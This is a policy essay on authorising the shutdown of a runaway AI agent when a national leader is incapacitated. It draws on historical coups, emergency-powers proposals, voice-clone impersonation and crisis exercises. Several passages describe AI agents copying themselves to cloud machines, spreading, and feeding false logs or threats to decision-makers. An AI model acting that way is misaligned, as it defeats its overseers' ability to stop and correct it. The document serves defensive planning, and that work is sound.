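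The objection is strongest against resistance that is secret and unlimited. Officials can ask for a written order and the reasons for it, consult a lawyer and insist on the normal channel without deciding that they know better than the leader. If the leader still insists on a lawful order, they should obey it, resign or start an incapacity procedure. Governments could also turn the defensible part of Schlesinger's instruction into a published rule that certain orders are valid only through a named office, so that nobody would need to improvise one for a particular president in his last week.

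### When the leader forbids a shutdown

Officials can resist a bad launch order by holding back. If a leader refuses to shut down a runaway AI system, however, they would have to act against his wishes, because asking him questions will not stop the system.

Under the model delegation, officials may act before the leader objects, but they lose that power once he cancels both the delegation and the order in writing. They can still show the cloud provider the evidence and ask it to suspend the accounts on its own authority. A company can drop a customer that has broken its terms without a government order, although the provider in the example has been unwilling to act alone. If it refuses, the officials must use an incapacity procedure.

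If a leader refuses a recommended action, the officials judging his fitness should first ask for his reasons and record them, since a fit leader may have good grounds for refusing. An answer unrelated to the question is better evidence of incapacity than the refusal itself.

### Tunisia, 1987

Zine El Abidine Ben Ali used a medical certificate to take the Tunisian presidency. President Habib Bourguiba was in his eighties and had been president for life since 1975. Ben Ali had been prime minister for five weeks and also controlled the interior ministry. In the early hours of 7 November 1987, seven doctors signed a statement that Bourguiba could no longer do his job, by later accounts without examining him that night. Under the constitution, the prime minister succeeded a president who was permanently incapacitated, so Ben Ali announced on the radio that morning that he had taken over.

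The claim was partly true. Bourguiba was frail, his decisions had become erratic, and many Tunisians welcomed the change. But no court or parliament had to confirm the diagnosis, and Bourguiba had no procedure for contesting it. He spent the rest of his life under guard. Ben Ali promised to end the presidency for life and then ruled for 23 years, until protests drove him out in January 2011.

### Moscow, August 1991

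In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to remove President Mikhail Gorbachev on an implausible claim of ill health. On 18 August a delegation went to his holiday house in Crimea and demanded that he declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers. He refused, and they kept him there with his telephones cut off. The next morning Vice President Gennady Yanayev announced that he had taken over because of Gorbachev's health. A committee that included Yanayev, the head of the KGB and the defence and interior ministers declared a six-month state of emergency in parts of the country.

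Boris Yeltsin, then president of the Russian republic, called the takeover a coup and demanded that doctors, including experts from the World Health Organization, examine Gorbachev. The chairman of the Soviet parliament scheduled a session for 26 August, a week after the takeover. The coup collapsed before then because crowds surrounded Yeltsin's headquarters and the security forces did not storm it. Gorbachev returned to Moscow on 22 August.

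Soldiers and crowds defeated the plotters, and formal safeguards did little. Yeltsin's demand for a medical examination of Gorbachev was still a useful and simple test, because an honest acting president could have agreed to it and Yanayev could not.

An AI emergency would give people plotting against a leader a better excuse for cutting off his telephones. They could say they were shutting down the network to contain an AI, announce that the leader was ill, and leave him no way to deny it. A government should therefore never accept one person's word for both the AI emergency and the leader's illness.

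### Emergencies that do not end

Even a lawful acting leader could use an AI emergency to gain powers that outlast it. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that AI will enlarge presidents' emergency powers. Wars and economic crises used to end, which limited the powers presidents took during them. AI gives hostile governments and criminals cheap ways to attack, so the threat may never seem to pass. Rozenshtein imagines a 48-hour attack on the power grid in which the president starts monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions, and nobody dismantles the monitoring afterwards.

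Rozenshtein argues that the other branches would not stop such misuse by a president, because a president acts before Congress can react, secrecy hides the details, and judges defer to claims of national security. He adds that the president's own AI systems might soon decide what counts as an emergency. In support, he points to more than 40 national emergencies still in force in 2025.

Events since his lecture support the first reason better than the third. In June 2026 the government took two Anthropic models offline within hours, and neither Congress nor a judge could have intervened that night. But in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Rozenshtein used as an example of expanding power. The ruling came about a year after the first of those tariffs, which is quick for a major case but too slow for anyone who needs protection overnight. The June controls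 also ended after 18 days, so an AI emergency need not become permanent.

If he is right that each AI crisis gives whoever holds office new powers, a deputy has more to gain from declaring the leader unfit during one. That makes it more important to limit what a stand-in can do.

### Rasser's 72 hours and 30 days

Rasser, who criticised the process behind the June order, has proposed a replacement. Congress would create an independent agency to evaluate the security risks of AI models, and would separately write a narrow emergency power. If a credible, acute threat appeared, the agency would carry out a 72-hour review, then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would check the finding, and the agency would have to publish or file a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if a deadline was missed.

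The remedy would depend on the danger:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the company would patch the model and monitor it.
- If the model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the company would restrict access and keep better logs.
- If people could get round the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency would impose temporary restrictions.
- An acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order and a classified review.

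Rasser argues that reviewers could assess a frontier model in three days because they would be testing only one specific claim, using results they already held from checking the model before release. The government's existing testing centre has done more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff. A review that starts at 03:40 on a Saturday also needs people on call.

If the agency had begun a review when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived on Friday 12 June, it would have finished on Monday evening. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the shutdown, so customers would have benefited more from the choice of remedies. If the reviewers had agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was narrow, the company could have patched the model while people kept using it. Whether or not the June order was retaliation, outsiders would also have had a written finding to judge.

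The design is too slow for the invented case because its review takes 72 hours and the decision window is six, so the order has to come before the review. The interior minister signs a 24-hour order at 03:40 on Saturday, and a minister renews it on Sunday and again on Monday. This keeps it in force until 03:40 on Tuesday, when the 72-hour review is due. If the reviewers find no threat, the order ends. Otherwise the agency takes over with a temporary order, which it must justify in full by the thirtieth day.

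### The safeguards and their cost in time

The times below are rough estimates for a small order like the one in the example.

| Safeguard | Delay before the order | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | 10 minutes for a few sentences | A full finding within 30 days |
| Expiry | None | A new decision at each renewal |
| Proportionate steps | 5 minutes to compare options | Adjustments as evidence arrives |
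| Outside validation | 30 minutes to compare two sets of logs | 72 hours to test the claim |
| Court review | Several hours if a judge must approve first | Days to months |
| Report to the legislature | None | A notice within hours, a debate within days |
| No lasting gain for whoever declares incapacity | None | None |

Writing down reasons, comparing options and checking logs would take about 45 minutes if done one after another. A two-hour pause ordered by one person could allow enough time for all three.

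Requiring written reasons for an order may expose a confused leader, who might sign it but struggle to write three sentences explaining it. The requirement does less against deliberate fraud, since Ben Ali had a signed medical certificate when he deposed Bourguiba. Written reasons still give a judge or journalist a definite claim to check, and nobody has one for Schlesinger's instruction.

**Expiry.** A short time limit doesn't hinder the response on the night, but officials can renew orders out of habit. Most of the emergencies that Rozenshtein counted lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents keep doing so. South Africa's constitution makes renewal progressively harder. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60 per cent. Expiry is less dangerous when the host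 wants the agent gone, because the provider in the example may keep the accounts closed after the order ends. A developer would probably switch its own product back on.

Requiring proportionate steps gives the best protection against an unfit leader for the few minutes it takes, because the leader must show why a smaller step would fail before ordering a national network shutdown. Officials should not have to try every smaller step first, since a fast-moving AI agent could spread in the meantime.

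Outsiders should check claims about both the AI and the leader's health. The cloud provider can check the developer's claim against its own records before anyone signs an order. To assess the leader's health, the government should use a doctor whom neither the leader nor the deputy picked during the crisis. An examination may take hours, and the government should not delay a small AI order for it.

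Requiring a judge's approval beforehand could use up most of the time available to act, so review should normally come after the order, as it would under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. A judge on call could hear the most urgent cases within a day, and could grant one short extension if the emergency had made the reviewers unreachable.

Reports to the legislature take little effort, but they are useful only if legislators can meet without permission from the person they are checking. The Soviet session came too late to have any effect. An acting leader should have to notify both his own party and the opposition within hours, and the legislature should vote within days.

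A law could deny lasting gain to anyone who declares a leader incapacitated, by barring them from keeping the office beyond the next election or standing in that election. This would add no delay, but it may make officials less willing to act. An American vice president might hesitate to sign a Section 4 declaration, even over an unconscious president, if signing meant giving up a political career. A milder rule would stop an acting leader from dismissing ministers, postponing elections or changing the order of succession. Under the model delegation, neither the duty director nor the minister who signs gains any other power.

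If Tunisian law had required Ben Ali to hand over power to an elected successor within months, the doctors' certificate would have been far less useful to him. But he might have changed that law, just as he held a referendum in 2002 to remove the limit on how many terms he could serve.

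## Verifying orders and rehearsing the plan

Written reasons, expiry dates and the other limits on misuse apply to orders from real officials. In the invented case, the cloud provider's night manager first has to confirm that the caller is the interior minister, because someone could imitate her voice to get a competitor's accounts closed or the runaway agent's accounts restored.

### Cloned voices

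In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April somebody had been impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The FBI added that a cloned voice and a real one "can sound nearly identical".

The next month, somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two people. These details come from a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The department sent the cable to its embassies on 3 July, Fortune (2025) reported, more than two weeks after the account appeared. Department officials thought the impostor probably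 wanted information or access to accounts.

By December the FBI had traced such impersonations back to 2023. According to its *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the impostors usually opened with a subject the target knew well and almost immediately asked to move to an encrypted app. Some then asked for an authentication code that would give them the target's contact list. With that list, an impostor can approach the target's colleagues while posing as someone they trust, so a familiar name on the night manager's screen would prove little.

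Seeing a caller on video does not prove who they are either. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a fake prime minister of Singapore who joined a Zoom call and helped defraud a man of US$3.8 million. In October 2026, Mexican authorities arrested a former state treasurer, his wife, his children and a bodyguard, whom they suspect of using cloned voices to extort judges, governors and employees of the presidency, according to *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (Jamaica Observer, 2026).

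These impostors wanted money, information or access, and none of them forged a government order to stop or restart a system. The cases show that ordinary criminals can use the technique, but they don't show how a cloud provider's staff would react to it. Staff who have read about cloned voices might also hang up on a real minister. A check therefore has to expose an impostor and convince a sceptical manager that a real order is genuine, and do both within minutes.

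### Codes, call-backs and a printed list

The FBI suggests listening for odd word choice and watching for lag or distorted hands, but it concedes that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. A tired manager at 03:40 should not have to try to spot a fake. The FBI's other advice is more useful because it works no matter how convincing the caller is. It recommends finding a number independently and calling back, confirming any new number through a channel already in use, and agreeing on a secret word.

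| Check | How it would work for the provider | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| One-time code | The manager picks a line on a printed code sheet, the caller reads out the code on that line, and both cross it out | Somebody has stolen the sheet or is threatening its owner |
| Call-back | The manager hangs up and rings the number published with the delegation | An attacker controls the telephone network, or nobody answers |
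| Printed list of deputies | The manager checks that the caller's office may give this order and who holds the office now | The list is out of date |

A single secret word suits a family, but anyone who overhears it can reuse it. Numbered codes avoid that problem. The manager should tell the caller only the line number, and should never read a code aloud to someone who calls offering to test the system. A caller who gives the correct code has the sheet but may still be acting under coercion. Each official could therefore have a second, "duress" code that sounds normal to a blackmailer beside her but alerts the cabinet secretariat.

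On the call-back, the secretariat should read out the accounts and machines the order covers and the hour it expires. If the call confirmed only that the minister had signed something, a forger could expand a genuine order. The second call should also use a different network from the first. Players in one RAND exercise pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have got into much of the world's telecommunications. If both calls ran through the provider's own internet telephones, a single failure would block both.

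The published delegation lists only offices, so the printed list has to add who holds each one and how to reach them. Paper still works when the network is down, and nobody can alter it remotely. But a list printed before a reshuffle would lead the manager to reject the new minister, so the secretariat should number each edition and replace it on the day an appointment changes. The provider should keep the list and the code sheet in different places.

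The manager also needs a rule for when one check succeeds and another fails. If the code is right but nobody answers the call-back, he could suspend a few accounts for two hours, because he can restore them. He should refuse to restart the agent or disconnect a region until both checks succeed. For power stations, Gruetzemacher would require two people to each prove their identity in person before a restart after an emergency shutdown.

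The duty director also needs to verify messages from the developer, because someone could pose as its engineers and report a runaway agent that does not exist. The developer should have its own code sheet and a published phone number.

### Evidence from outside the system

A genuine order can still be wrong if whoever signed it had false information. The false logs and threats that Colgan and colleagues warn about could come from the AI system itself, so planners cannot treat them as unlikely accidents.

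Decision-makers need some evidence that neither the system nor its developer could have altered. In the hypothetical case, this could include the provider's billing records, a network carrier's traffic counts, the electricity used by the rented machines and reports from organisations the agent has attacked. Reassuring logs from the developer would not justify standing down if the carrier was still recording the agent's traffic. Outside records would also help expose anyone who forged alarming logs to get a healthy service switched off.

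Governments have little of this evidence now. Somani and colleagues found that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how that dependence affected senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals exploited FlowGPT, a fictional model funded by their own government. They had only the developer's account of the risk and could not judge how serious it was. They also had a conflict of interest, because acting against the developer meant admitting their own failure.

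Pressure on individuals is harder to detect than false data. Officials should not take messages or arguments from the AI system while they decide whether to stop it. Anyone who receives a threat should be able to pass the decision to the next person on the list without explaining why, since a blackmailed official may be unwilling to reveal the secret being used against them. Some might use this rule to avoid a hard choice, but that would delay the decision by only a few minutes, and somebody else would still make it.

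### What the plans ask for

In a plan published in July 2025, Somani and colleagues ask governments and developers to agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect one. Developers would write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. Governments would consider making companies report incidents, and would protect employees who raise the alarm.

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework would use automatic stops for accidents and require human authorisation for each step against a hostile AI. If somebody tampers with an automatic stop, it should disconnect the system. Engineers can test an automatic stop by tripping it, but only a rehearsal can test whether people will authorise a step in time.

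He suggests that officials take a measure when the harm from the incident roughly reaches the harm the measure would cause. To apply this, they would need to know what the AI was doing, but his framework doesn't cover detection and verification. His most serious measures require "extremely high-confidence verification", which he accepts may not be available quickly.

### Where the exercises stalled

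RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours, with 11 to 14 people playing senior members of the National Security Council and a facilitator playing the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts. Only the last group consisted entirely of officials.

The players first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible, and discussion stalled. If China was, the players would consider the attack an act of war and want to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was, they would want China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not pursue both, so some looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres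 the attacker might have entered.

In the second half, set a week later, the four groups learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide. All four wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines first, but they did not know which those were or whether the government could shut them down. They wanted a detailed plan written before the crisis. Shamir and colleagues likewise found that officials without agreed thresholds spent their time debating what they faced. After the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) team ran an exercise in Washington, participant Peter Huang said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

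The Robot Insurgency exercise had fifty players, two-thirds of them analysts, so it cannot show how a real Security Council would behave. It also did not test impaired leadership, because nobody played the president and each session ended with advice to him. Players discussed shutdowns but did not have to get an order to a company and see whether it obeyed.

Many rehearsals already take place. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*, and ten runs of its scenario about an AI-generated virus involved 119 people. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been rehearsing the public and political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026). These company rehearsals prepare for the aftermath and would not help anyone find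 a deputy in the middle of the night.

### How many things have to work

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines what a government must be able to do across many possible AI crises, without predicting which will happen. In one example, close to the invented case, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud machines, and planners ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers could be used to stop it.

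An August 2026 pilot assessed 13 government capabilities, such as containing a model already in use, against 28 scenarios. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13, with no realistic substitute for any of them. The pilot concluded that governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance, and that a government with only some of them might in effect have none.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a response needs 12 things to work and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of working. The chance that all 12 work is then only 54 per cent. If each had a 99 per cent chance, the combined chance would be 89 per cent.

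The pilot is too small to show that real emergencies need 12 capabilities. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 on their list, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They call the ratings informed guesses where no government has ever acted. They assumed a generally competent government and did not measure what any particular country can do. They present the numbers mainly as a demonstration of the method.

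Their practical advice depends less on the numbers. They recommend that governments name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check which contacts at AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators would take part in a response. Both steps take few resources, and a drill can show whether those contacts answer.

### A drill for the invented case

The drill should use the real office-holders, the provider's real night staff and a harmless program running on a few test accounts. The provider can then carry out a real suspension without affecting customers. Participants know the drill will happen within three months, but not on which night. Organisers issue a separate code sheet, begin every message with the word "exercise" and agree on a phrase that stops the drill if a real emergency occurs.

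- 23:00: an organiser tells the head of government's bodyguard that he has fallen. He takes no more calls.
- 03:00: the developer reports copies of the agent at the provider.
- 03:10: the duty director records the trigger and rings the minister responsible for AI emergencies, who this time is at home and answers.
- 03:14: an organiser takes the minister's telephone away in the middle of the conversation and tells nobody else.
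- 04:15: a caller using a clone of the head of government's voice, made with his consent, tells the provider to restore the accounts.
- 08:00: the drill ends.

Removing the minister at 03:14 exposes a gap in the model delegation, which gives each person ten minutes to answer. He did answer, so the duty director might keep waiting, thinking he was reading the evidence. The delegation should give the minister ten minutes to decide, so that the interior minister takes over at 03:20 if he hasn't.

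The limits below are suggestions.

| What to time or record | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Time from the fall until the duty officer hears of it | More than 15 minutes, or the bodyguard asks the leader's permission first |
| Time from the developer's report to the recorded trigger, and the evidence used | More than 20 minutes, or nothing except the developer's own logs |
| Time from the minister's disappearance to a signed order | More than 30 minutes |
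| Time from the signature to the suspension, and each check made | More than 30 minutes, or no call-back |
| The actions ordered | Anything on the delegation's excluded list |
| Each player's written answer at 03:30 to the question "Who can decide now?" | Any name except the interior minister's |

Regardless of the times recorded, the drill has failed if the test accounts are still running at 08:00, the provider obeys the cloned voice, or the manager refuses the interior minister's genuine order. Organisers should record every unanswered call and wrong number, even when the drill goes well, because the same fault might matter more next time.

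Leaders may dislike rehearsing their own incapacity, and a published list of failures would help an attacker. The government could publish the date and overall result, and show the details to a legislative committee. Participants who expect a drill will probably do better than they would on an ordinary night, so the recorded times are likely to be shorter than those in a real crisis.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a plan works, because a plan that fails half the time would still pass four in a row about once in 16 attempts. Test calls to the published number are easy enough to make every week, at a different hour of the night. If the number went unanswered one time in twenty, the chance of 59 successful calls in a row would be under 5 per cent. Full drills are better for finding gaps, so each one should remove different people. The next could remove the clerk who answers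 the call-back number, since the delegation provides a substitute for every minister but not for the clerk.
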